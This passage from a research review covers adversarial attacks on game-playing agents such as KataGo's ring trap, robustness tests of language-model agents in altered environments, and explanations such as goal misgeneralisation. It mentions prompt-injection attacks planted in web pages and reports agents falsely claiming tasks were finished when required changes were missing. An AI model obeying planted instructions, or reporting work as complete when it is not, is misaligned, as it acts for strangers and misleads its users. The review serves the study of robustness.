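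The adversary beats KataGo but is poor at Go. A Go novice on the team won games against the adversary by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The team also let the public play it online for a month, and after more than 2,300 games it ranked about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. This comparison is imperfect because the adversary still predicted its opponents' moves as if they were KataGo. But people beat it because they noticed threats that KataGo missed, so better predictions would probably not have helped it much.

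People can also use the trap. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it by studying the adversary's games. Without a computer's help, he then won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available on a public Go server, a version of KataGo run by somebody else. He also won after giving it nine free stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

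The weakness is much more serious because the adversary found a general plan that a person can understand and adapt to a new opponent. If it had found only one exact sequence of moves, a small change to the program or a little randomness might have been enough to stop it.

The adversary that beat the latest KataGo network also did well against a version from about a quarter of the way through training, but not against an even earlier one. Wang and colleagues think this earlier version didn't notice the danger either, but played many unnecessary defensive moves, as beginners do, and some of them happened to save it. The failure predictor for the simulated humanoid relied on weaker versions of an agent failing in similar ways to the final one, which at least one weaker version of KataGo didn't do.

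### Three defences

In December 2022, Wu set 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games to begin from positions with rings, some of which came from the adversary's games. By May 2023, the original adversary could no longer beat KataGo when KataGo used even a little search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, after which it won 47% of games against the May 2023 network searching with 4,096 visits. It still used the ring trap, but in a different part of the board.

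In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two others. The table gives their results for newly trained adversaries. The last column compares the computing used to train the adversary, including any earlier adversary it started from, with that used to train the defended program.

| Defended program | Type of attack | Program's visits | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's computing |
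|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
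| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Program with a vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, apparently because it expects to take one back. But the rules forbid a move that repeats an earlier position. *Beyond the Board* (2024) explains that this prevents the recapture and lets the adversary revive a group that had seemed lost. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives an input marking the moves that the rule forbids. The attack works less well when KataGo searches more.

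In February 2024, Wu added positions from the gift attack and the latest ring attack to KataGo's training. That ring attack's win rate fell from 65% to 3% against the May 2024 network. But another new adversary, using a larger, longer ring, beat the same network 75% of the time.

After another year of KataGo's defensive training, the new adversary took only about 290 GPU-days to train, starting from the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network. That is less than 1% of the computing used for the May 2024 network. Wang and colleagues had suggested that with much more training on such positions, exploiting KataGo might eventually require too much computing to be practical. They had roughly estimated that a 90% win rate against the May 2023 network could take 10,000 GPU-days.

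For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an adversary to beat KataGo and training KataGo to beat the adversary. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. After nine rounds, it beat every adversary it had trained against, usually in more than 95% of games with 256 visits. A tester who used only those adversaries would have concluded that the defence worked.

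A new adversary trained against the final defended version of KataGo still won most games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary, starting from an early network that hadn't yet learned the ring trap or played against any of the intermediate versions. It still found a ring attack, and won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so the defence did make some attacks much harder.

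The nine rounds also made KataGo weaker at ordinary Go. The original, undefended network won 66% of games against the final version when both used 4,096 visits.

The third defence used a different type of neural network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, in which each layer combines information from neighbouring points. Wu had suggested that such a network learns a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on large rings. A vision transformer can combine information from the whole board in a single layer, so Tseng and colleagues trained a new Go program with one. They estimated that it reached the level of top human players with 32,768 visits per move, and it won two of three games against professionals.

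The new program still lost 78% of games to a ring attack. The adversary's 467% in the table looks high mainly because the program had only 563 GPU-days of training, and adapting the original adversary took about 410. Without any adaptation, the original adversary won 2.5% of games against the program at 512 visits, a small share but remarkable for an opponent that loses to beginners. The weakness can't be due only to convolutional networks, although a deeper transformer or another design might avoid it.

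People find the various rings similar and about equally easy to defend against. KataGo seems to have learned to handle the particular kinds in its training without learning the general idea. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one attack took little computing. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. But a defender has to stop every attack, because an attacker needs only one that works.

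### One program, or all agents trained by self-play?

These failures are very unlikely to be peculiar to KataGo, given results with other programs. Without further training, the original adversary won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, both of which were playing at a superhuman level. These win rates are low, but the adversary was still predicting its opponents' moves with KataGo's network. People, who can adjust their plans, have done much better, using the ring trap to beat Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt. Tseng and colleagues also list Golaxy as vulnerable.

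Another team independently trained opponents against a copy of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program whose training method KataGo largely follows. According to Wang and colleagues, these opponents won 90% of games when the copy used no search and 65% when it used 800 visits.

Self-play is harder to rule out as the cause, because nearly all these programs learned by it or something close to it. The humanoids did too, and *Adversarial Policies* lists this as a limitation. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely explanation now that they have ruled out convolutional networks as the only cause.

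Self-play can fail even in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose an agent always trains to beat its latest version. If it starts with rock, it will switch to paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each version beats the one before, but the agent never gets better. Training against all earlier versions avoids this in theory, and idealised forms of self-play reach an unbeatable strategy. But those guarantees don't cover neural networks that play a limited number of games.

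In Go, a second problem is that both players in self-play share the same blind spots. Suppose a ring occasionally appears, and both players wrongly judge it to be safe. The opponent then never tries to capture it. The ring's survival seems to confirm that it was safe, so more games of this kind would only reinforce the mistake.

The ring positions that Wu added broke this pattern by starting games with the danger already on the board. They helped somewhat, which supports the explanation, but KataGo still fails on new kinds of ring, so self-play may not be the whole problem. Another possible cause is that neural networks generalise poorly from the examples they receive.

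A direct test would be to train an equally strong Go program by a different method and attack it in the same way. Tseng and colleagues suggest methods that maintain a varied population of opponents, or a method that another team used to play the board game Stratego, but they didn't test either. Even if one of these methods solved the problem in Go, self-play couldn't explain the failures in mazes and on race tracks, where the agents had no opponent.

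### Attacks and defences since 2024

Few tests of new defences in Go have been published since the study by Tseng and colleagues, last revised in January 2025. Tseng and colleagues mention one concurrent project in which a part-convolutional, part-transformer network handled a set of ring positions better but remained vulnerable. The most recent KataGo network with published results against a newly trained adversary appears to date from May 2024. KataGo began releasing stronger networks with a larger design that month, but Tseng and colleagues didn't test them.

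Researchers still use both of the original targets. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents an attack method that uses large language models, and it includes the humanoid sumo game. The sumo adversary receives rewards for staying upright and for gaining an advantage over its opponent, with less weight on staying upright as it wins more often. *CheatBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents cheat, uses KataGo as a strong Go opponent. Its KataGo network has the same design as the December 2023 and May 2024 networks that Tseng and colleagues defeated, but the test doesn't measure whether the ring trap still works against it.

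## Tests of language-model agents in altered environments

KataGo and the simulated humanoids learned nearly everything they could do by reinforcement learning in a single environment. Today's leading agents start from a language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text, or from a vision-language model, which is also trained on images. Developers then train the model further, partly by reinforcement learning, to use tools. For instance, the model in *OpenForgeRL* (2026) sees an Ubuntu desktop through screenshots and works with a mouse, a keyboard, a command line and a file editor.

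When such an agent fails, the cause may lie in the original training, the later training, or the software that connects the model to its tools. The software alone can have a large effect. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on web tasks. It completed 61% of them when it received each page as text but 10% when it received only screenshots, so reinforcement learning can't explain all of these agents' failures.

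### Three designs that look alike

A researcher can test an agent that books flights on a website by giving it a harder or unfamiliar task, such as booking a trip with five stops or using a site with an odd calendar. The researcher picks the change in advance, and every agent faces the same one. A low score shows that the agent lacks some skill or doesn't adapt, but the change is unlikely to be the worst possible one for that agent.

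A researcher can also optimise the site against one agent by running the agent on many versions of the page and keeping those where it books the wrong flight. DeepMind's maze search worked this way. The agent's success rate on the resulting pages depends on how extensively the researcher searched, so it doesn't measure how well the agent does on ordinary websites.

Finally, a test may plant malicious instructions in the page to make the agent do something its user didn't ask for. An agent that fails this test may be able to book the flight, but it has followed instructions from someone other than its user. The test designs can overlap, since an attacker can also optimise the planted text against a particular agent.

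### Mazes with an unexplained switch

*Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (November 2026) uses unfamiliar tasks. It introduces MultiNet v2.0, a collection of mazes that the model sees from above. The model can turn left or right, move forward, pick up or toggle an object, or declare that it is done.

The researchers do not tell the model what the objects in the maze do. Some mazes have a key that opens a door of the same colour. Others have a switch, drawn as a circle on the floor, that opens a gate elsewhere. The researchers can add or remove one mechanism at a time while keeping the drawing style, actions and scoring the same, so a difference in success between two mazes has fewer possible explanations than a difference between two separate games.

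A program calculated the shortest solution to every maze, which confirmed that all of them were solvable. The model could take up to three times as many actions as the shortest solution, which left some room to explore. An episode also ended if the model got stuck for 30 steps. Each model tried 50 mazes once.

| Model | Solved, of 15 mazes without a switch | Solved, of 35 mazes with a switch |
|---|---|---|
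| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.6-27B | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 0 |

The three older models solved 6 mazes in 150 attempts, and the two newer ones solved 18 in 100. The researchers attribute the failures in mazes with switches to the models not experimenting to learn what an unfamiliar object does. In 38 of their 105 attempts at these mazes, the older models stood on a working switch that would have opened the gate if toggled once, but they flipped a switch only twice. GPT-6 Astra tried to pick up switches 63 times and never toggled one while standing on it. Claude Opus 5.5 tried to pick them up 108 times. Both also tried to open the gate directly, as if it were a door.

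Prior knowledge of a similar environment can also cause failures. Opus 5.5 failed eight of the mazes without a switch. In these, it got stuck repeating actions that did nothing, mostly trying to pick up a key from the neighbouring cell. This works in MiniGrid, a well-known set of mazes on which the new environment builds, but in the new mazes the agent has to stand on the key. An agent trained from scratch in the new mazes would not have started with this habit.

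One result fits the researchers' explanation less well. In preliminary tests on 15 other mazes, the three older models succeeded in 27 of 45 attempts when they received a text description of the current state, and in 25 when the researchers also explained how every mechanism worked. If not knowing the rules were the main obstacle, describing the mechanisms should have helped.

Removing the text description, however, cut the number of solutions from 27 to 5. The main tests used images alone, so some failures may come from not seeing what an action had changed. Explaining the switch in the image-only version would help to separate these failures from failures to work out the switch. The study also includes only one unfamiliar mechanism, and it has no human players, so we don't know how easily people would work out the switch.

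### The same task on an altered website

Measuring success with and without a change shows more clearly what the change did. Yin and colleagues ran 519 tasks on seven websites, once normally and once with an alteration such as a slow connection, a hidden button or a false "Saved" message. Each task's instruction and test for success stayed the same. The researchers allowed only alterations that a competent user could notice and work around.

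| | Success on the normal site | Success on the altered site |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 45% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 28% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 33% | 15% |
| People, first attempt at 140 of the tasks | 76% | 66% |

The six agents lost an average of 23 percentage points, compared with 10 for people. In 75% of the agents' failures, the agent said it had finished when a required change was missing. False confirmations were especially damaging. The agents failed in 70% of the runs that included one, even though rechecking the saved data would have revealed the problem.

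Yin and colleagues also report that the agents failed, on average, 49% of the altered tasks that they had solved on the normal site. This figure somewhat overstates the effect of the alterations, because an agent can fail a task it has solved before even when nothing has changed (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, 2026). An agent with a 70% chance of success on every task would fail about 30% of the tasks it had solved if it tried them again. The drop of 23 points doesn't have this bias, because it compares all the tasks in both conditions.

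Phone agents have similar trouble. In *AndroidReality* (2026), every agent lost between 13 and 36 points when researchers altered the phone's environment, for example by enlarging the text or rotating the screen. The agents often kept tapping where a button used to be.

### Wrong tool results and unfamiliar homes

In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave agents 400 tasks that required using simulated tools in sequence, such as a stock-price lookup followed by a currency converter. In one version, a tool returned wrong data in the correct format the first time the agent called it, but would return the right data if called again. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 71% to 7%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 77% to 6%.

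The researchers then warned the models that tools might fail and advised them on how to recover, which raised the success rates to 43% and 28%. Much of the original failure therefore came from not checking for errors, since the same models could often recover once warned. Their success rates were still far below normal.

Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in *AgentPerturb*. They removed information, added irrelevant information or introduced errors in four places: the user's request, the written procedures, the record of earlier work and the tool descriptions. On office tasks from banking, consulting and law, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score fell from 85.5 to 80.6 and Claude Opus 5's from 81.0 to 68.2. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest score of all the models before the changes, 88.0, but also the largest drop, to 47.0.

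Xu and colleagues read 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed an altered task after solving the original. In 27 of them, the model gave no sign of noticing that anything might be wrong. Some of the changes, however, were to the user's request rather than the agent's environment. On a second set of tasks, the most damaging change by far was leaving information out of the request, which mainly tests whether an agent asks questions when it should.

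An environment can also be unfamiliar without containing any faults. ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built simulated homes for *HomeLoop*, in which a model controls a robot and reads household sensors. A smoke alarm may mean a burning pan, a resident cooking dinner or a broken sensor, and each requires a different response. The researchers ran most tests in one house, then tested Gemma 4 31B, a model with public weights, in ten others.

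Gemma completed 73 of 174 tasks (42%) in the new homes. It would have completed 60% if it had done as well as in the original house. In the original house, it correctly left the stove on while a resident was cooking, but it switched the stove off in seven of the eight new homes where the researchers tested this. A scripted agent completed all 174 tasks, so all were possible. Gemma tried each task only once, so some of the individual differences are probably due to chance.

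### A search against robot-arm models

*Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) searched for a particular model's weaknesses, unlike the studies discussed so far. Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They learn mainly by imitating recorded demonstrations, so their failures show that an agent can be brittle in this way without reinforcement learning.

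In a simulator, the model had to pick up an object and put it down somewhere else. Each environment setting was a list of 25 numbers that fixed the positions of the objects, camera and light, and the table's colour and shine. The search used CMA-ES to propose new settings and, like MADRID in football, kept an archive that rewarded variety. Variety here meant differences in the model's internal activations at the start of an episode.

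The search ran the model four times in each setting and gave no credit to settings where it failed all four times, because those might be impossible. The researchers compared the search with random changes close to the standard setting. For both methods, they kept only settings where the model had both succeeded and failed at least once, then evaluated the models on one-fifth of those settings.

| Model | Standard tasks | Random changes | Searched settings |
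|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 98% | 77% | 38% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96% | 56% | 47% |
| π0-FAST | 97% | 29% | 55% |

The search found settings in which π0.5, the strongest of the three, performed much worse than it did under random changes. Random changes were enough to make π0-FAST perform poorly, and it scored higher in the searched settings, perhaps because the search selected for variety as well as failure.

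The rule against complete failures excludes impossible settings, but it also excludes many of the failures that matter most. If a model succeeds 5% of the time in some setting, there is an 81% chance that it fails all four trials and the search discards the setting. π0.5's worst-case success rate is therefore probably much lower than 38%.

Zhao and colleagues also trained π0.5 on its own successful attempts in settings from the search. Its success rate in held-out settings rose from 38% to 82%, while its success rate on the standard tasks fell slightly, to 96%. The held-out settings came from the search against the original model, so a new search might well find other settings where the retrained model fails.

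### Instructions planted by other people

Models from every major developer are vulnerable to malicious instructions. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) cites a large competition that found this vulnerability across model families. An agent can't protect itself by ignoring web pages, because they also contain the information it needs for its task.

Training an agent against an adversary that keeps adapting to it can help. In *AdvSim2Real*, Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) trained a web agent this way, then tested it on 150 web tasks with a different adversary. The trained agent completed 33.6% more tasks than the original, a relative gain that would take an agent from 30 completed tasks to about 40.

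We can't tell from these results how well the agent copes with a slow website or an unusual layout. Most of the changes Yin and colleagues made involved no attempt to give the agent new orders, but they also included phishing emails, so the two kinds of test overlap somewhat.

### What newer models do better

Agents have become much better at ordinary computer tasks. When researchers introduced OSWorld, a set of 369 tasks on a real desktop, in 2024, the best model completed 12% and people completed 72%. According to *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026), leading agents had passed 85% on a revised version by July 2026. The best agent completes only 21% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0 because those tasks are harder, taking a person about an hour and a half.

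The newer models also navigated the mazes better, though this did not help them with the switch. Claude Opus 4.8 walked into a wall on 82% of its forward moves, compared with 2% for Claude Opus 5.5. The older models never solved a maze that needed more than 45 actions, while both newer models solved mazes that needed more than 75.

It is less clear whether newer models cope better with altered environments. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the three most capable models lost, on average, less than half as large a share of their score as the others, but capability and robustness were only weakly related overall. GLM-5.2 lost a smaller share of its score than GLM-5.1 on the office tasks (27% against 41%) but a larger share on the second set (56% against 22%). However, each model had only one normal run on each of the second set's 25 tasks, so one more success would raise its normal score by four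 points.

Zhu and colleagues compared six models with public weights and found that a tenfold increase in size was associated with an 18-point higher success rate on normal tasks, but only a 5-point higher rate of recovery from tool faults. The evidence for this trend is limited because it comes from only six models, made by different developers. Still, the trend is consistent with the large gain from a simple warning, which suggests that checking for errors is partly a habit that an otherwise capable model can lack.

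### Averages over alterations and the worst case

None of the tests that altered websites, tools or homes for general-purpose models searched for the alteration that would most reduce a particular model's performance. Yin and colleagues paired each task with one alteration. Trying several on each task and keeping the most damaging would almost certainly have lowered the success rates, and would be an easy first step towards a real search.

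Most of the studies also ran each altered task only once or twice. A drop of 23 points could mean that the agent became less reliable on every task, or that it now fails nearly a quarter of the tasks every time. Only repeated runs can distinguish between these, and the difference matters to anyone who has to do one of those tasks every day.

Some tests repeat each task and count only the best attempt. In *RealGUINoise*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran agents on web and phone tasks with pop-ups, delays and other disturbances, and counted a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each attempt would score 87.5% on average by this measure. Even so, the seven agents' scores fell by 14% to 79% of their original values.

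The mazes with switches come closest to the simple mazes in which DeepMind's agents failed almost every time. GPT-6 Astra failed all 35, so if these are typical of mazes with a switch, its true success rate in them is below about 8% with 95% confidence. But the researchers found this weakness by designing a mechanism they expected to be unfamiliar, and a model may have many other weaknesses that nobody has thought to test for.

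Large searches are rare partly because they are expensive. The 50 maze attempts cost $44 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $265 with Kimi K2.6. At those prices, a search of 20,000 episodes would cost about $17,000 with Opus or $106,000 with Kimi. Running 110,000 random episodes, the average number needed to see the humanoid fall once, would cost about $96,000 or $582,000. A large company could afford either search, but the studies of general-purpose models described here ran between about 40 and a few thousand episodes per model.

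## Why high average performance leaves failures behind

Long training doesn't prevent these failures. TiZero trained for 45 days and still shot into its own goal, and KataGo became better than any human without learning to protect a ring of stones. Researchers have proposed several explanations, and more than one may apply to the same agent. The simplest is that rare failures barely lower an agent's average score.

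### Rare failures cost almost nothing

Standard reinforcement learning tries to maximise the average return over the training distribution. Let F be the set of settings in which an agent fails, let ε be their total probability in training, and suppose that every return lies between 0 and R. The average return then has two parts:

average(π) = (1 − ε) · E[V(π, θ) | θ outside F] + ε · E[V(π, θ) | θ in F]

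The second part is εR if the agent gets the maximum return everywhere in F, and 0 if it gets nothing there. Failing in every one of these settings therefore lowers the average by at most

ε · R

If ε is 0.00001 and an agent earns 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, its performance in F can change its overall success rate by at most 0.001 percentage points. In a million training episodes, only about ten take place in F. If the network updates after every 1,000 episodes, about 99% of the updates include no episode from F. Even those ten episodes may teach the agent nothing if it never reaches the goal in them, because it then earns no reward.

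A developer who watches the average wouldn't notice the problem either. They would need roughly 100 million test episodes just to make the standard error as small as the difference between a 99% and a 99.001% success rate.

Training can even favour the failure. With a discount factor of 0.99, reaching the goal at step 49 instead of step 50 raises the return by about 0.006. A habit that saves this one step in one maze in 1,000 therefore raises the average return by about 0.000006, which is as much as the agent would gain by solving every maze in F at step 50. If the habit saves the step in two mazes in 1,000, it raises the average return even if it makes every maze in F unsolvable.

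These numbers are realistic. An agent with the median humanoid's final failure rate would fall only two or three times in a training run as long as the humanoid's.

The bound shows that a failure may persist through training, but it doesn't explain why the agent fails in those settings. Any particular 10-by-10 maze has a negligible probability, so failing in it would barely lower average performance, yet a good agent solves most of the mazes it has never seen. Something else must determine which ones it fails. The bound also explains little about the racing agent, which crashed in 11% of its episodes. When a setting never occurs in training, as with the untidy kitchens in Overcooked, ε is zero and training does nothing directly to prevent failure there.

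### Memorised mazes

An agent that trains on a fixed set of mazes can memorise what to do in each one instead of learning to navigate. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018), in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much this happens. They trained agents on between 10 and 10,000 grid mazes with objects to collect and objects to avoid, then tested them in mazes the agents had not seen. The highest possible return was 2.1 in every maze.

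In a second version, each object's reward in the training mazes had a 50% chance of changing sign, so an object worth collecting in one maze might be worth avoiding in the next. No general rule predicts these rewards, so an agent can do well only by memorising. The table shows the results for a convolutional network in the simplest mazes.

| Training mazes | Normal rewards: training | Normal rewards: new mazes | Random rewards: training | Random rewards: new mazes |
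|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

The four groups with normal rewards all had perfect returns in training, but in new mazes they ranged from useless to nearly perfect. The agents also almost completely memorised 1,000 mazes with random rewards.

Researchers had often tried to catch memorisation by adding randomness to familiar settings. Zhang and colleagues tried two such methods, starting the agent in a random cell and making it repeat its previous action 25% of the time. Neither worked well, because agents that did badly in new mazes could recover from small disturbances in familiar ones and still score highly there. Testing agents in separate mazes revealed the memorisation immediately.

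Memorisation in this strong sense can't explain the most interesting failures, because an agent that has only memorised its training mazes does badly on average in new ones. DeepMind's maze agents performed at human level on average in generated mazes, and the humanoid almost never fell when started in poses it was very unlikely to have seen before, so these agents must have learned something general.

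But an agent with a high average in new mazes can still fail in some of them. If timing out scores about −1, an agent could fail completely in 1.6% of new mazes, score perfectly in the rest, and still have an average that rounds to 2.1. A weaker version of the explanation is that training includes too few examples of some kinds of setting, so the agent generalises badly to those even though it generalises well where it has many similar examples.

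*Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton, Filos and colleagues, 2019) reports failures of this sort in 5-by-5 grids, each with one goal and one cell of lava. Agents that performed perfectly on their training grids still walked into the lava in some new ones, even after training on 1,000 grids. Every training grid had contained lava, so the agents had failed to apply what they had learned about it to new layouts.

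Thin coverage makes a failure more likely, but unfamiliarity alone isn't enough to cause one, as the humanoids' wins against randomly moving opponents show.

### Agents that didn't use a map

In *A Critical Investigation of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation*, Dhiman, Banerjee and colleagues (2018) found a case where training on more mazes did not steadily reduce failures, which suggests that thin coverage is not the whole problem. Their agent moved through three-dimensional mazes with a first-person view. Each time it reached the goal, it earned 10 points and restarted elsewhere in the same maze, with the goal in the same place. An episode lasted 1,200 steps, so an agent that remembered the maze could return to the goal many times.

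The researchers divided the time the agent took to first find the goal by its average time on later visits. An agent that needs 300 steps at first and 100 on average afterwards has a ratio of 3. A ratio of about 1 means the agent gains nothing from having already found the goal.

When the agent was trained and tested in a single maze, with the goal in a new place each episode, the ratio was generally above 1. The agent was therefore using what it had learned about the goal's position, though it often missed the shortest route. For agents trained on up to 1,000 mazes and tested on 100 new ones, the ratios showed no evidence of this ability. Their average reward rose when the number of training mazes increased from 10 to 100, but not significantly from 100 to 1,000.

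Dhiman and colleagues also tested the agents in two simple mazes, each with only two routes to the goal. The agents took the shorter route 50.4% of the time in one maze and 42.6% in the other, about as often as if they had chosen at random.

The agent that trained on 1,000 mazes also had a ratio close to 1 in ten mazes from its training set, so unfamiliar mazes can't be the only reason. Dhiman and colleagues suggest that it had learned a general way of exploring that works reasonably well everywhere, and that 100 mazes were enough to learn it. If so, training on more mazes of the same kind did little to make the agent learn anything better. They tested only one type of network, and one with a better memory might have learned more from the same mazes.

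This result helps explain how an agent can perform well on average and still fail in a simple maze. For example, an agent that always moves towards the most open space could reach the goal in most mazes but go round in circles in a few, even though those few might not look difficult to a person.

### A coin that was always in the same place

An agent can also learn to follow a cue that coincides with the reward throughout training but not elsewhere. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using CoinRun, a game from the Procgen suite. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. The agents trained on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall.

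The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. It had learned to move right, which in training worked as well as going to the coin and was apparently easier to learn. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the same experiment as an example.

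The agent might instead have learned to run to the wall. To test this, Langosco and colleagues let it pass through the wall at the end. It kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. But the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall, so two parts of the agent had learned different cues.

The 100,000 levels varied in almost every way except the coin's position, which was always at the end. When the researchers put the coin in a random place in only 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it far less often. The agent therefore needed variety in the coin's position, and another 100,000 levels with the coin at the end would probably not have helped.

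Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and training guarantees only that a policy's average return is within δ of the best possible. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves that a policy that perfectly pursues the wrong goal can still meet this standard if the settings that distinguish the two goals make up no more than δ of training. This is the εR bound applied to a wrong goal, and like that bound, it shows only that the failure is possible.

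Their experiments suggest that an agent that has found an easy cue may keep pursuing the wrong goal under much stronger training pressure. In one task, a mouse had to find cheese that was usually in the top left corner of a maze. With ordinary training, the mouse kept favouring the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in at least about 10% of the training mazes. The threshold was also about 10% in a second task, and 1% in a third. Training on settings with high estimated regret usually worked at lower shares. At 1%, ignoring the cheese could lower the average reward per episode by up to 0.01, which is 1,000 times the loss in the example with ε = 0.00001.

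It's hard to predict which cue an agent will prefer. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, following colour over shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in small mazes and tested each with 276 pairs of objects. Shape usually mattered more than colour.

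The agents' choices mostly followed a ranking of the objects. Brown and Young gave each object a score and used the scores to predict which of two objects an agent would choose more often, and they were right for 89.7% of held-out pairs. Preferences from an earlier stage of training also survived a later stage with a different goal, so two agents that finish training in the same environment may fail differently because of what they learned earlier.

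### Wrong goals and lost competence

An agent that runs past the coin fails differently from one that falls into a pit because the level looks unfamiliar. Both get a low return, but the first still has its skills. Langosco and colleagues think this may make it more dangerous, since a capable agent with the wrong goal can reach much worse situations than one that lacks the skills.

One proposed way to tell whether a failing agent pursued the wrong goal is to compare how well two models explain its path. In the first, the agent is heading for some cell in the grid, though not necessarily the right one. In the second, it reacts to whatever is next to it according to a fixed rule. If the first model explains the path better and the return is low, the agent has probably pursued the wrong goal.

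The researchers tested this method on paths they had constructed themselves. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that the agent was pursuing a goal when the paths led efficiently to the goal's old position, and 0.07 when the agent wandered at random until it came across a route it had memorised. The method is practical only in very simple environments. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) also points out that Langosco and colleagues never formally define a low return.

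Several of the failures found by search are fairly easy to classify. A humanoid that falls over, for example, has lost its competence. KataGo's failures don't fit well as either a loss of competence or pursuit of the wrong goal, because its play is skilful and aimed at winning, but it wrongly evaluates one group of stones as safe. A misleading cue could still be the cause. If KataGo evaluates safety by a local pattern, as its creator suggested, that pattern may be reliable in nearly all ordinary games but wrong for large rings of stones.

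In the DeepMind mazes, a researcher could look at where the agent goes. If it heads for the same kind of place each time, such as the end of the longest corridor, it has probably learned a misleading cue. If it turns back and forth in one corner, it has more likely stopped navigating competently.

### When an agent should hedge

According to *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021), an agent trained on a limited number of settings can't be sure how to interpret a new one, even if its observations contain everything it needs. It should therefore act as if part of the world were hidden from it, but standard training doesn't teach it to do so.

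Suppose that a goal lies behind one of two doors, and a sign shows which. The agent has learned to read every sign in its training mazes perfectly, but it reads only 80% of new signs correctly. It can try up to 100 times, and each wrong try costs one point. These are the average costs of three policies:

| Policy | Cost in training mazes | Cost in new mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Always try the door on the sign | 0 | 20 |
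| Try the door on the sign, then switch if it is wrong | 0 | 0.2 |
| Pick at random each time, favouring the door on the sign by 2 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The first policy is perfect in training, but when it misreads a sign, it tries the same wrong door 100 times. The second wastes a hundredth as many tries in new mazes, but training doesn't favor it over the first because the agent never picks a wrong door during training. The third is the best policy available to an agent that can't remember its last try, but training discourages it.

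Ghosh and colleagues observed this behaviour in an experiment with pictures of clothes. The agent had to name the item in a picture and could keep guessing until it was right, losing a point for each wrong guess. When a standard agent guessed wrong on a new picture, it repeated the guess. A version that ruled out each wrong answer and moved on to its next choice did much better on new pictures, although both performed equally well in training.

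They then built a method that trains four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels and penalises them for differing from a combined policy. The combined policy keeps any action that at least one of the four makes likely, so it spreads its choices over more actions when they differ. After training on 200 levels from each of four Procgen games, the method beat a standard agent on new levels in three games and matched it in the fourth. With only 50 training levels of the maze game, the standard agent ended up worse in new mazes than an untrained agent moving at random. The new method avoided this decline.

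This supports the argument, but part of the improvement could have other causes. For example, training four linked policies may also make memorisation harder. An ensemble without the penalty also did better than the standard agent, though by less.

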